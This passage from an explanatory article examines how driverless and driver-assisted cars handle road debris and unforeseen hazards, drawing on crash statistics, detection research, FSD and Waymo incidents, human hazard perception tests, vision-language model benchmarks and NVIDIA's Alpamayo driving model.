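An earlier study, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Prevalence of Motor Vehicle Crashes Involving Road Debris, United States, 2011-2014* (2016), estimated a similar number of crashes a year (50,658) but more deaths (125). The two studies used different methods, so the lower death estimate in the newer one does not show that debris has become less deadly. The earlier study attributed about two-thirds of debris crashes to items falling from vehicles. In the newer study, vehicle parts, cargo, tools and building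 materials accounted for more than half of all debris crashes, and over 70% of those in which the police knew what the object was.

Tyres were the most common object in the Michigan reports. The reviewers also found seven mattresses or box springs, six sofas, five kayaks, a chicken coop and a cattle trough. Few drivers have met a chicken coop on a highway, but it is still a known kind of object. The police never identified the object in about a fifth of the crashes.

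Trying to avoid debris can be more dangerous than hitting it.

| United States, 2018–2023 | Crashes | Deaths | Deaths per 1,000 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle struck, or was struck by, a falling object | 139,701 | 101 | 0.7 |
| Vehicle struck an object at rest in the road | 145,436 | 122 | 0.8 |
| Driver avoided an object, then crashed | 34,586 | 210 | 6.1 |

Crashes after an attempt to avoid debris accounted for 11% of the total but 49% of the deaths. CDLLife described a video of one such crash, which the California Highway Patrol shared in April 2026. A Tesla driver veered onto the left shoulder to avoid debris, found another vehicle there, swerved back into traffic and hit a car, which flew into the front of a truck. The table shows that a system needs to do more than avoid the object, but it cannot show that swerving is generally the wrong choice, because it leaves out every swerve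 that succeeded.

### Noticing an object without a name for it

A conventional object detector draws a box around each object it recognises and labels it from a fixed list. If the list doesn't include sofas, the detector may label a sofa as a car or miss it.

Developers can reduce this problem with a catch-all class. *TruckDrive* (Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues, 2026), a highway dataset from the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics and Princeton University, groups lost cargo, potholes and traffic cones as "road obstructions". The LostAndFound benchmark gives more than 30 types of obstacle a single label (*What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, 2025). A network trained this way can learn what obstacles have in common, though only from the obstacles in its training data.

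An occupancy map lets a car avoid an object without identifying it. The software divides the space around the car into small cells and marks each one as filled or free, and the planner keeps the car out of the filled ones. This can work for unknown objects because any solid surface usually reflects some of a lidar's light. The advantage can disappear if a network must also classify what fills each cell. Networks with a fixed list of classes tend to assign unknown objects to known classes, according to *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2025), which presents a method for flagging such objects as anomalies.

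Occupancy maps also have trouble with small and distant objects. When Ghilotti and colleagues extended an end-to-end driving model to cover an area 250 metres square, memory limits restricted them to a grid of 200 by 200 cells. Each cell was 1.25 metres across, wider than many pieces of debris. In their tests, small debris and lost cargo disappeared from coarse grids.

Detecting objects from far away matters most for trucks. Ghilotti and colleagues note that a fully loaded truck travelling at 120 km/h needs more than 150 to 200 metres to stop. They trained three 3D detectors on their highway data and scored them on mean average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more objects and makes fewer false detections. The best of the three, which used lidar and cameras, scored 32% for objects within 50 metres and 23% for those between 150 and 250 metres. A camera-only detector fell from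 36% to 0.3% over the same ranges. These scores cover all classes of object, including cars and trucks, so small debris would probably be even harder to detect.

A third method, anomaly segmentation, scores each part of a camera image by how little it resembles anything the system knows. A recent example comes from Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026), in *SAFe*. They use two general-purpose vision networks to turn each patch of an image into a list of numbers, written z. A further model, trained on street scenes with 19 labelled classes, estimates how likely that list would be if the patch belonged to each class. The overall likelihood of the patch is

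p(z) = the sum, over all known classes y, of p(z | y) × P(y)

where P(y) is how common class y is in the training data. A patch of ordinary road fits the class "road", so p(z) is high. A patch of sofa fits none of the classes well, so p(z) is low and the patch receives a high anomaly score. Another network then divides the image into segments, and the software averages the score over each one, so that a sofa stands out as a whole object instead of a scatter of suspicious patches.

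SAFe compares the scene with old examples, but it treats the lack of a match as a warning. This weakens the critics' premise that learning systems only match new scenes to old examples.

On ObstacleTrack, a public test with small obstacles on the road surface, SAFe had an average precision of 95.5%, the highest of the methods its developers compared. With its threshold set to catch 95% of obstacle pixels, it wrongly flagged 0.04% of other pixels. In a two-megapixel image, that is at most about 800 pixels, which could still look like a small object if they were clustered together.

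SAFe did much worse on the road-anomaly tests of ISSU, a larger benchmark. When trained on a different set of street scenes, it had an average precision of about 30% and wrongly flagged 17% to 20% of ordinary pixels. It is also far too slow for a moving car, because it took 7.7 seconds to process each image, and a car at 70 mph would travel 240 metres in that time.

One of its refinements could hide a hazard such as a tree lying across the road. To reduce false alarms, Delić and colleagues suppress the anomaly score of anything that the segmentation network identifies as road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation or sky.

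### Deciding whether the object matters

A plastic bag and a steel plate can fill the same cells in an occupancy map and receive equally high anomaly scores. A car should drive on if the object is the bag, but brake or change lanes if it is the plate. Melanie Mitchell's example of the paper bag and the broken glass concerns this kind of judgement. A benchmark that gives every obstacle the same label cannot test this judgement.

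A vehicle can sometimes decide how to respond to an object without identifying it. The decision depends on properties such as height, weight and stiffness, some of which a camera or lidar can detect. A bag that lifts in the wake of the car in front is evidently light. Weight is harder to judge when the object lies still, because an empty cardboard box looks the same as a full one.

*Knowledge Graphs as World Models for Semantic Material-Aware Obstacle Handling* (2025) describes software that chose a response based on an object's size and material. The researchers put fifteen obstacles in front of a simulated car while another car blocked the next lane. The car made an emergency stop for a plastic chair and a shopping cart, and drove straight on for the other thirteen. In the researchers' model, both objects were hard for the car to pass over, and either might bounce into nearby vehicles.

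This is the kind of abstraction the critics mean, since a rule about tall objects that bounce can apply to things nobody has listed. However, the researchers wrote the rules themselves. A car on a real highway would also have to estimate an object's size and material quickly and from far away.

### Missed objects and needless braking

Any system that looks for debris will miss some real obstacles and brake for some things that are harmless or not there. Making the system more sensitive reduces the first kind of mistake but increases the second.

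A simple calculation shows where the balance might lie. Let p be the probability that the thing ahead is dangerous, H the harm from hitting it if it is, and B the harm from braking hard when it is not. If braking would prevent the collision, it is worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × B, or equivalently p > B / (B + H)

If a collision would be 50 times as harmful as needless braking, the car should brake whenever the probability of danger is above about 2%. Close to that threshold, only about one hard stop in 50 would be necessary. Passengers would find such a car unbearable, and the driver behind might not stop in time. The calculation changes if the car can slow down gently while it collects more evidence, because doing so does little harm if the alarm is false.

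False alarms are harder to control because debris is rare. Suppose a system examines ten images a second and raises a false alarm in one image out of 100,000. At 70 mph it would raise one about every 190 miles, whereas Americans have roughly one debris crash per 60 million miles driven. Drivers encounter debris far more often than they crash because of it, but most of this system's alarms could still be false. Engineers can require the system to detect a hazard in several images before the car brakes, but at 70 mph the car travels about 3 metres in every extra tenth of a second.

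People who test driverless cars have been hurt by needless braking. In 2026 TechCrunch obtained injury records for Waymo and Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports a total of at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025. Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. One driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no known reason. Zoox drivers said their cars braked abruptly, sometimes for debris that did not exist, and told TechCrunch that the cars were still braking too hard in July 2026.

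These reports show that false braking can injure people, but not how often it happens. They do not give the number of miles driven, and Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* notes that OSHA's narrow reporting rules leave the records incomplete. Some of the hard stops happened because the driving system had shut down, which is unrelated to debris. The people hurt were also test drivers, whose job includes riding in cars with software that is not ready for the public.

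Better sensors, better training and a better choice of where to look can each reduce both kinds of mistake at once. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) describes a method that adds hypothetical objects to the scene and uses the planning software to test whether each would change the car's decision. A stronger detector then rechecks the places where an object would matter. In one recorded scene, the recheck found a car that the first pass had missed, parked partly in the lane with a person at its open trunk. In another, the first pass had drawn one oversized box around several distant vehicles, which would have made the car brake hard. The recheck replaced it with separate, smaller boxes, and the car kept its speed. However, these examples come from recorded drives, and the objects were ordinary vehicles.

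Steering away from an object involves a similar trade-off. In May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. In its recall report, published by NHTSA, Waymo attributes this to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

### Stopping for an object at 70 mph

A car travelling at 70 mph covers 31.3 metres every second. If it brakes at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, the distance it needs to stop is

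stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking rate)

The second term is 31.3² / 14, or about 70 metres. The delay is the time between the object's appearance and the start of braking. The table compares a human driver who takes 1.5 seconds with a computer that takes 0.3 seconds. Both follow the vehicle in front at a two-second gap, which is 63 metres at this speed.

| | Driver, 1.5 s delay | Computer, 0.3 s delay |
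|---|---|---|
| Distance covered before braking | 47 m | 9 m |
| Distance covered while braking | 70 m | 70 m |
| Total stopping distance | 117 m | 79 m |
| Speed on reaching an object 63 m ahead | 62 mph | 34 mph |
| Gap needed to stop in time | 3.7 s | 2.5 s |

If the object ahead stops instantly, neither the computer nor the human driver can stop before reaching it, since even a driver with no delay would need 70 metres. The faster response still helps, because the computer's car would hit the object with about a quarter of its original energy, compared with more than three-quarters for the human driver's car.

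Objects that fall from a moving vehicle usually slide or tumble forward, which gives the driver behind more room. But a driver faces the same problem as in the table when the vehicle in front passes over something already lying in the road. Fred Lambert describes such a case in Electrek's *Tesla influencers tried Elon Musk’s coast-to-coast self-driving, crashed before 60 miles* (2025). In 2020, Lambert was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on when the truck ahead drove over a blown-out tyre. With a ditch on the right, a car on the left and perhaps two seconds to react, Lambert braked but hit the tyre.

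A car can sometimes swerve around an object in less distance than it needs to stop. If it could accelerate sideways at 4 m/s² and then straighten up at the same rate, it would move 2 metres to the side in about 1.4 seconds, while travelling 44 metres down the road. With the delay included, the computer would need about 54 metres and the human driver about 91. The computer could therefore just get round a narrow object that it had no room to stop for. This calculation is optimistic because it ignores the time a car takes to respond to the steering, and the manoeuvre is safe only if the space alongside is clear. A system with sensors on all sides can track that space continuously, while a surprised driver may have to look first.

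The 1.5 seconds in the table is an assumption, because human response times to surprise vary widely and are hard to measure. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out that real traffic often offers no clear moment from which to time a response. For example, a driver gradually recognises a dark shape in the distance as an obstacle. Researchers can instead model the driver as accumulating surprising evidence until they act.

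Drivers also wait when they have time. *A New Approach to Customization of Collision Warning Systems to Individual Drivers* (2014) discusses measurements of drivers approaching a traffic signal as it turned yellow. Those farther away took longer to brake, probably by choice. Average response times therefore include both the time drivers need and the time they choose to wait. When the evidence is unclear, the delay can be much longer than 1.5 seconds. In the Iowa tyre study, about a third of the surprised drivers did nothing until the experimenter spoke.

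The computer's 0.3 seconds is also an assumption, and it applies only once the object is visible and the software has recognised it as a threat. A system loses part of its advantage if it needs several consistent images before it reacts, or if it can tell a plate from a bag only at close range.

The safest response therefore begins before the object appears. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety advises drivers not to tailgate and to search the road at least 12 to 15 seconds ahead, or 375 to 470 metres at 70 mph. A longer gap helps against every kind of debris, so a driver or a computer can prepare for an object without predicting what it will be. Either needs more specific anticipation to recognise an insecure load as a warning and drop back or change lanes before it falls.

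### Tesla's supervised system and objects in the road

The best-known debris failures involve Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Despite its name, FSD is driver assistance and not a driverless system.

In September 2025, Justin Demaree and a friend left San Diego to cross the United States on FSD. About 60 miles in, their Model Y hit a metal ramp at roughly 75 mph and left the ground. *Tesla Fan Attempts Coast-To-Coast FSD Drive* (Dnistran, 2025) reports that FSD neither braked nor swerved. The repair estimate was more than $22,000, including about $17,000 for a battery with a fault that predated the crash.

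The two people in the car did no better than the software. According to Electrek, the passenger saw the object well in advance, but the driver's hands stayed off the wheel until the last second. Futurism's *Bumpy Road* adds that the passenger first thought it looked like roadkill. By the time it was clear what the object was, the car had almost reached it.

The video, filmed inside the car, does not show why the software failed. The software may have missed the ramp, or detected it and taken it for something flat or soft. Tesla's internal logs could show which happened. Tesla's cars rely on cameras and have no lidar, so the software has to work out an object's height from images. One collision is not enough to estimate a failure rate, and Demaree reported completing an earlier 1,000-mile trip on FSD without taking over. However, Jalopnik reported that car reviewers at Edmunds had to steer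 round debris themselves because a 2026 Model Y on FSD would not avoid it, which is some independent evidence of a wider weakness.

In August 2026, two owners posted videos of similar failures with FSD v14.1 Lite, a version for older Teslas. One shows a car approaching a fallen tree at night without slowing until the driver stops it. The driver reported the same result in three more attempts at the same spot. According to Williams, in *Tesla's FSD Lite Seems To Have A Hard Time Seeing Trees*, the other video appears to show a car hitting a large log at 32 mph.

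The tree video is more informative than most such clips because the repeated attempts suggest a consistent failure instead of a momentary one. But the only evidence is the owners' own posts, and because the driver intervened, nobody knows whether the car would have braked late. The result also cannot be applied to newer Teslas without further evidence, because FSD Lite runs on a computer introduced in 2019 with much less memory than newer cars have, and uses 1.2-megapixel cameras instead of 5-megapixel ones.

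A fallen tree is large and not unusual, and the car needed only to detect that something large was blocking the road. Critics could reasonably count the video as evidence against this particular system, but the failure does not look like a lack of abstract reasoning.

### Debris and driverless vehicles

Waymo's cars have hit debris too. In June 2025 a Waymo in Austin was following another vehicle at 31 mph when that vehicle struck a stationary piece of debris. The debris moved across the road and the Waymo hit it (NHTSA, *Report 30270-11146*). In December 2025 the front left tyre of a Waymo in Atlanta struck debris at 25 mph (NHTSA, *Report 30270-13506*). The most difficult case was in April 2026, when a Waymo was travelling at 63 mph in San Mateo, California, and debris from the opposite side of the highway flew over the concrete median and landed in its lane (NHTSA, *Report 30270-14629*).

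None of the three collisions led to a reported injury. They cannot show how well Waymo's cars handle debris overall, because companies have to report collisions but not the objects their cars avoid. A human driver might well have hit the debris in San Mateo, but the Atlanta collision looks more avoidable because the car hit an object in the road at low speed.

Evidence of successful avoidance comes mainly from the companies. *Detecting and avoiding a ladder in the road*, a video from the truck developer Aurora, shows one of its trucks detecting a ladder from more than 150 metres away and steering round it. At 65 mph, a truck would cover 150 metres in about five seconds. Aurora does not date the clip or say whether a person was on board to supervise. It also chose which encounter to publish, so the video shows that the system can avoid a ladder but not how reliably it does so.

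Reporters have watched Aurora's trucks avoid a blown tyre, a simulated horse and other staged obstacles on a test track. The trucks detected the obstacles from more than a quarter of a mile away, but they were travelling at only 35 mph and nothing unexpected happened (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024).

In May 2026, an out-of-control car hit a freeway wall in Los Angeles and came to rest directly in the path of a driverless Waymo taxi, which steered round it, as KABC's *Waymo driverless car avoids crash on 10 Freeway in LA, video shows* (2026) reported. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, posted the video and said that the taxi had detected the situation early. However, the obstacle was a car, which is the kind of object Waymo's software is best at recognising.

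The ladder example is closer to what the critics have in mind, but it does not show that the truck could handle a kind of object that was not in its training data. Aurora says it trained the system to respond to "all kinds of road debris", and ladders are common enough on American highways that the training data may well have included some.

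## Foreseeing a hazard before it appears: hazard perception tests for people and models

Suppose a car is following a lorry at 70 mph. One of the straps holding down the boards on the lorry's open bed has come loose, and the stack leans a little further at every bend. Nothing has fallen yet, so there is no obstacle to detect, but a driver can foresee one. Only friction and the straps keep the boards in place when the lorry brakes or turns, and with one strap loose, the next bump or bend may shift them.

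The driver can respond by changing lanes or dropping back, which is easy but takes time. Widening a two-second gap to four seconds adds 63 metres, and a car that slows by 5 mph needs about 28 seconds to fall back that far. A driver who waits for the boards to slide no longer has time for either and must brake hard or swerve.

Dropping back does so little harm that the driver does not need to be sure of a collision to do it. If hitting the boards would be 10,000 times as harmful as dropping back needlessly, then by the calculation used earlier for emergency braking, dropping back is worthwhile when the chance of a collision is above about 0.01%.

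Expecting a load to fall after seeing a loose strap is anticipation, and it may also involve abstraction. A driver who has seen many loose straps may recognise the sign, but needs to understand why loads fall to foresee the hazard from a load they have never seen on a lorry, such as a piano.

### How the British test works

Since November 2002, learner drivers in Britain have had to pass a video hazard perception test. They watch clips filmed from a driver's viewpoint and click when they see a "developing hazard", something that may require them to change speed or direction. According to the government article *Hazard perception clips get a modern makeover*, car drivers see 14 clips containing 15 such hazards and need 44 points out of 75 to pass.

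Each hazard has a scoring window that opens when a skilled driver could first predict the hazard and closes when the hazard is obvious. Helman, Weekley and Marino (2025), in *Validation of CGI hazard perception clips*, give the example of an emergency vehicle approaching a narrow bridge. The window opens when the vehicle's blue lights and the bridge are just visible, and closes when the vehicle reaches the bridge. The window has five parts, and a click earns five points in the first part and one in the last. Clicks outside the window earn nothing. Under the official guidance, *Hazard perception test*, wrong clicks lose no points, but anyone who clicks continuously or in a pattern will not score.

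The test therefore rewards people for spotting a hazard early in its development, which is later than when they could first suspect it. In the official example, a parked car is only a potential hazard, and clicking on it scores nothing until its indicator starts to flash. By that standard, the scoring window for the lorry might open only when the boards began to slide, and a driver who had dropped back half a minute earlier would score nothing for doing so. Raftery and Wundersitz (2026), in *Literature Review on Hazard Perception Tests*, acknowledge that scoring windows could penalise safe drivers who respond early, but report that studies of this problem found no effect on the results of the tests they examined.

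### What experienced drivers do better

Helman and colleagues gave official clips to 105 people who had held a licence for at least ten years and to 73 learners, most of whom had never driven on a road. They scored each click from 0 to 100 by how much of the window remained. The experienced drivers averaged 55.6 and the learners 48.3.

The difference between the groups is modest. Cohen's d, the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within each group, is about 0.4. A randomly chosen experienced driver would outscore a randomly chosen learner about 60% of the time. Almost as many learners (84%) as experienced drivers (86%) clicked within the average window, so the experienced drivers' main advantage was speed.

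A click does not show what the person saw or expected. In the tests in *Hazard prediction discriminates between novice and experienced drivers* (Crundall, 2016), the screen went black just before the hazard appeared, and participants said what the source of the hazard was, where it was and what would happen next. Crundall ran three experiments with different groups of students and included clips without hazards to discourage guessing.

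| | Number of drivers | Experienced | Novices or learners | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helman and colleagues: timed clicks | 178 | 55.6 | 48.3 | About 0.4 |
| Crundall: short, medium and long clips | 30 | 77.8% | 54.1% | 2.5 |
| Crundall: clips stopped early or late | 42 | 79.9% | 69.5% | 0.97 |
| Crundall: visible and hidden sources of hazard | 30 | 81.6% | 59.6% | 1.52 |

Crundall found large differences between the groups, but the samples were small. In the first experiment, each group had 15 students, and the "experienced" group had been driving only 1.6 years longer on average. A larger study is unlikely to find a d of 2.5 from such a small difference in experience.

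Raftery and Wundersitz describe two studies that compared the formats directly, with conflicting results. In the first, which used clips from Spain, China and Britain, experienced drivers did better only when they had to predict what came next. The second, *A novel driving assessment combining hazard perception, hazard prediction and theory questions*, tested 60 learners and 60 experienced drivers on computer-animated hazards. Experienced drivers did better in both formats, and their advantage was larger in the timed one.

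In Crundall's second experiment, predictions were 88% accurate when the clip stopped immediately before the hazard, but 57% accurate when it stopped about 1.25 seconds earlier. Experienced drivers still predicted hazards better than less experienced drivers at the earlier point, but they also found prediction much harder there and often could not tell what was coming.

### Whether test scores predict crashes

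People who do badly on these tests tend to crash more often, although the size of the effect varies. A study by Boufous and colleagues (2011), which Raftery and Wundersitz review, followed 20,822 young drivers in New South Wales, Australia. Those who had failed the state's test at least twice were 1.83 times as likely to crash over the next year as those who had passed first time (95% confidence interval 1.27 to 2.63). The increase appeared only among men, for whom the ratio was 2.5.

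In *Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash involvement?*, Horswill, Hill and Wetton (2015) found that Queensland drivers who failed the test were 25% more likely (confidence interval 6% to 48%) to crash in the following year, not counting crashes while parking or reversing. They set the pass mark with a statistical method that finds the score that best separates two groups, so the result may overstate how well the test predicts crashes.

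The reported effect of the British test is much smaller. According to Raftery and Wundersitz, a survey by Wells and colleagues (2008) found that new drivers who took the test reported 3% fewer crashes of the relevant kinds than those who qualified without it. Among those who took it, the rate was 4.5% lower for higher scorers than for the lowest scorers. Both figures are self-reported, and only about half of the drivers surveyed answered the first questionnaire.

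Training experiments give a better idea of whether the skill itself makes people safer. *The efficacy of hazard perception training and education* (Prabhakharan, Bennett and colleagues, 2024) combined earlier studies and found that training produced moderate to large improvements in hazard perception. In one randomised trial covered by Raftery and Wundersitz, drivers who took a six-week online course braked heavily less often and spent less time speeding than an untrained group. But in a Californian trial of a single 40-minute session, young drivers improved on the test without having fewer crashes overall, although crashes did fall among the men. There are also many crashes that anticipation would not prevent, such as being hit from behind.

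### Abstraction or practice

These results show that experienced drivers anticipate hazards better, but they may do so by recognising signs they have seen on many other roads rather than by reasoning from general principles.

Studies in which the last frame stays on the screen support practice as the explanation. Raftery and Wundersitz report that novices and experienced drivers do not reliably differ on these tests, probably because everyone has time to search the picture for clues. If so, novices already have much of the relevant general knowledge, and experience helps them look in the right place and judge what they see quickly enough. *Effects of hazard types on drivers' risk rating and hazard response* similarly cites studies in which young novices noticed hazards as early as experienced drivers but took longer to respond. The surprised drivers in the tyre simulator had a related problem,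 since they could work out what to do once they knew what had failed.

The best evidence for abstraction comes from Crundall's third experiment. In some clips the source of the hazard was visible, such as a pedestrian walking towards the kerb. In others drivers had to infer it from something else, such as a parked van that could conceal a pedestrian. Experienced drivers predicted both kinds of hazard about equally well, while novices did much worse when the source was hidden. Inferring that a pedestrian might be behind a van seems to require some knowledge of how roads work. Crundall also suggests a simpler explanation, that novices have met fewer hazards of this kind.

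Research on mental effort is also mixed. In Crundall's first experiment, novices did worse on clips averaging 44 seconds than on shorter ones, but experienced drivers did not. This fits the idea that experienced drivers draw on stored patterns instead of working everything out. But in an older experiment by McKenna and Farrand, people recited random letters during a hazard test, and experienced drivers responded so much more slowly that they lost their advantage. The distraction should have affected an automatic habit less. Crundall replies that reciting letters may have interfered with judging the danger, not with predicting it.

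One of the official clips that Helman and colleagues tested showed an unusual combination of things. Experienced drivers averaged 32 on it and learners averaged 45, although the experienced drivers should have done particularly well if they relied on abstraction. Helman and colleagues speculate that the learners recognised the combination from training materials. This was one hazard out of 18, so the result may not mean much.

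The official clips show everyday scenes, so they cannot settle the matter. A better test would use familiar causes in unfamiliar forms, such as a piano on castors rolling slightly on the back of a lorry. Someone who had only learned to watch for flapping straps might miss it. The research so far suggests that drivers anticipate hazards mostly through practised recognition and can reason more generally if they have time. Critics of driverless cars tend to credit people with a stronger ability than this.

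### Testing models on hazards they cannot yet see

Researchers have begun to give similar tests to vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text. Charoenpitaks and colleagues explored hazard prediction with these models in work first released in 2023. *COOOL* (2024), short for "Challenge of Out-of-Label", is a test built around hazards missing from the usual lists of labelled objects. *2COOOL* (2025), the outline of a follow-up workshop, describes more than 200 dashcam videos with hazards such as smoke and plastic bags blowing across the road. A competition entry, *Zero-shot Hazard Identification in Autonomous Driving* (2024), lists the tasks as identifying the driver's reaction, picking out the hazardous object and describing it. These tasks mostly test whether a system can recognise unusual things already in view.

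*Predicting Risks Before They Happen* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tests anticipation more directly. Its dataset, PotentialRiskQA, contains 523 driving scenes. For each scene, experts marked when the first warning sign appeared, when the hazard became visible and when a collision or near-collision occurred. The model receives five frames covering two seconds, all from before the hazard is visible. It must describe the scene, identify the warning sign, infer the hazard and recommend an action.

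Liu and colleagues tested seven small models, with 1 to 8 billion adjustable values, before and after training them on part of the dataset and other driving material. Another AI model graded the answers against the experts' notes on a scale from 0 to 1, where a third meant "weakly correct" and two-thirds "mostly correct". The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the two largest models. The last two rows cover all scenes of each type, including those used in training.

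| Qwen3-VL-8B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the hazard, test scenes | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Avoiding unsupported hazards, test scenes | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Recommending an action, test scenes | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Identifying the hazard, falling objects and cargo | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Identifying the hazard, ordinary blind spots | 0.27 | 0.45 |

Training improved the recommended actions far more than the model's understanding of the hazard. The difference was even clearer for the smallest model, whose action score rose from 0.33 to 0.79 while its hazard score barely changed, from 0.26 to 0.27. Every scene in the dataset leads up to a hazard, so a model could learn that slowing down is usually a good answer without working out why. If it did, its recommendation to slow down would not be evidence of abstraction, even if it was right.

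Before training on the dataset, the model scored 0.61 on falling cargo, one of its best categories, so its general training had apparently taught it something about loose loads. Like Crundall's novices, it did much worse on blind spots, where the source of the danger is hidden. The falling cargo score does not show that the model could handle a kind of hazard absent from its training, because loose loads are a familiar hazard and some of the clips came from public video sites that its original training data may have included.

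One selected example comes closer to the abstraction critics have in mind. A lorry was approaching a tunnel, carrying cargo taller than the opening. Before training, one model's answer mentioned only that the lorry might hide other vehicles, and recommended maintaining speed. After training, its answer connected the cargo's height with the tunnel's and recommended braking. The same connection would apply to any tall load and low opening.

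The failures are closer to what critics would predict. Liu and colleagues found that 81% of the low-scoring answers they examined from the trained Qwen model contained errors about which object was where or what it was doing. Models also commonly picked the wrong clue and matched it to a familiar type of danger.

*BD-HazardVLM* (Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results on 500 still images of roads in Bangladesh. Three small models were 88% to 89% accurate at saying whether a hazard was present, but answering "yes" every time would have scored 89%. They were only 1.6% to 12.4% accurate at saying whether the danger was immediate or might develop later, and always answering that it might develop later would have scored 81%. The model that was best at judging severity identified none of the 58 most severe cases. The labels are open to dispute, because one student labelled each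 image before a review and a still image doesn't show speed.

Neither study tested the strongest models or gave people the same questions. *OmniTraffic* (2026) did both, but its questions cover traffic reasoning in general, such as how lanes connect and what signals mean. Gemini-3-Pro, the best of 11 models, scored 72.4%, while ten people without special expertise scored 92.9%. The model was slightly better than the people at matching views from different cameras but much worse at following how traffic changed over time, which anticipating hazards also requires. *OmniTraffic* doesn't show how the latest models would compare with experienced drivers on a test like Crundall's.

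### From a right answer to a safe response

People and models both have an advantage in these tests because they know to look for a hazard. Candidates in the British test know that every clip contains at least one. On a real road most lorries shed nothing, so a system could score well on a set of hazard clips and still raise constant false alarms in traffic. The low scores in PotentialRiskQA for avoiding unsupported hazards suggest this is a real problem.

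*Observe Before You Alert* (2026) criticises tests built around accidents because they reveal little about needless warnings or behaviour in normal driving. It proposes scoring warning systems on how many dangers they catch, how early they warn and how many false alerts they give. The same three measures would suit a driverless car if changes in speed or position were scored instead of warnings.

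Models can also partly pass some tests without seeing the road. *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (2026) compared models that saw accident videos with models that saw only the multiple-choice questions and answers. On one of the four question sets, MM-AU, adding the video did not improve the accuracy of any of the four vision-language models, and often reduced it. Accuracy on another set, TrafficQA, depended much more on the video, so the weakness comes from how researchers write the questions rather than from video tests in general.

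A model may answer questions about hazards correctly and still not drive more safely. *Vision and Language* (2026) notes that driving question sets usually check whether a description or chain of reasoning is correct, not whether it leads to safer braking or yielding. A driving model may also state one action and carry out another. Liu and colleagues found some evidence of a practical benefit when they fed their trained model's internal signals into a simple path planner. On recorded drives, the planner's overall score rose from 67.1 to 71.1 out of 100, while changing only the wording of the instructions made almost no difference. But the planner never controlled a car, so the test could not show how its choices would have changed what happened next.

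Speed is another obstacle. In PotentialRiskQA, the typical interval between the first sign of a hazard and its appearance was 1.63 seconds. Qwen3-VL-8B took 2.35 seconds to write out its full reasoning on a data-centre processor and 2.02 seconds to give only an action, so in a typical scene the hazard would appear before the model finished. A smaller model produced its full reasoning in 1.49 seconds, which would leave almost no time to act before the hazard appeared. A badly tied load is easier to handle because the loose strap may be visible for minutes. The car could take two seconds to reason and still have the 28 seconds it needs to drop back.

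## Alpamayo: a driving model that states its reasons

Alpamayo is a family of driving models from the chipmaker NVIDIA, meant to reason fast enough for a moving car. They are vision-language-action models, networks that take in images and text and output words and driving actions. For each scene, the model writes a short reasoning trace stating what the car should do and why, and then produces a path. NVIDIA introduced the design in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) and reported that the whole process takes 99 milliseconds. Qwen3-VL-8B needed about 20 times as long to recommend an action in the hazard tests.

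NVIDIA released the first Alpamayo model in January 2026 to address the long tail of rare driving situations. According to IT-Online's *Nvidia’s Alpamayo family accelerates reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development* (2026), the company said these cases call for models that can reason about cause and effect, especially in situations outside their training.

### Why imitation struggles with rare scenes

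Most end-to-end driving models learn by imitation. Engineers train them to produce a path close to the one a human driver took in the same recorded scene. This works well for situations that drivers meet thousands of times.

A model that learns by copying human drivers has few examples of rare hazards to learn from. NVIDIA's recordings for Alpamayo-R1 covered 80,000 hours of driving in more than 1,700 cities. If drivers meet a certain hazard once in 20,000 hours, that many hours would contain about four examples of it. Training lowers the average error over all the recordings, so four examples have little effect. The recordings also show what drivers did but not why. If a driver moves left past a mattress, the network has to infer that the mattress was the reason.

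A network can also learn shortcuts. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) explains that a car's present speed usually predicts its speed a moment later, because most driving is uneventful. If a network relies on this, the car keeps going at the same speed and brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. Engineers call this the copycat problem. It fits the critics' description of machines that only repeat the past, and it can occur in ordinary traffic as well as in rare events.

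### Language models as judges of odd scenes

Before Alpamayo, researchers had proposed leaving the driving to conventional software and using a language model to assess odd scenes, an approach Elhafsi and colleagues explored in 2023. One of their examples was a lorry carrying traffic lights, which Tesla's Autopilot had misinterpreted. The detector correctly identifies the traffic lights but cannot determine that lights on the back of a lorry do not control the road. The researchers described the detected objects to a language model and asked whether any could mislead the car.

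Language models were too slow to do this continuously. In 2024 Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues proposed a fast monitor that compares each new scene with ordinary ones and runs a slower language model only when something looks unusual. The language model then chooses a fallback. While the model runs, the planner keeps to paths from which the car can still carry out any available fallback.

This arrangement works only if the monitor detects the oddity and engineers have prepared a suitable fallback. Marco Pavone, a member of both research teams, later conceived and guided the Alpamayo project, which combines reasoning and driving in one model.

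### From camera images to a path

Alpamayo-R1 takes in two seconds of video from two forward-facing cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto, and a record of the car's recent motion. It converts the images into tokens, the units that a language model processes. An image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens.

The tokens go to the backbone, a vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason. NVIDIA had already trained it on 3.7 million questions and answers about images and video to give it some common sense about the physical world. Its further training covered driving, robotics, healthcare, logistics and other fields. The backbone generates the reasoning trace one token at a time, and each token depends on the images, the car's motion and the words so far.

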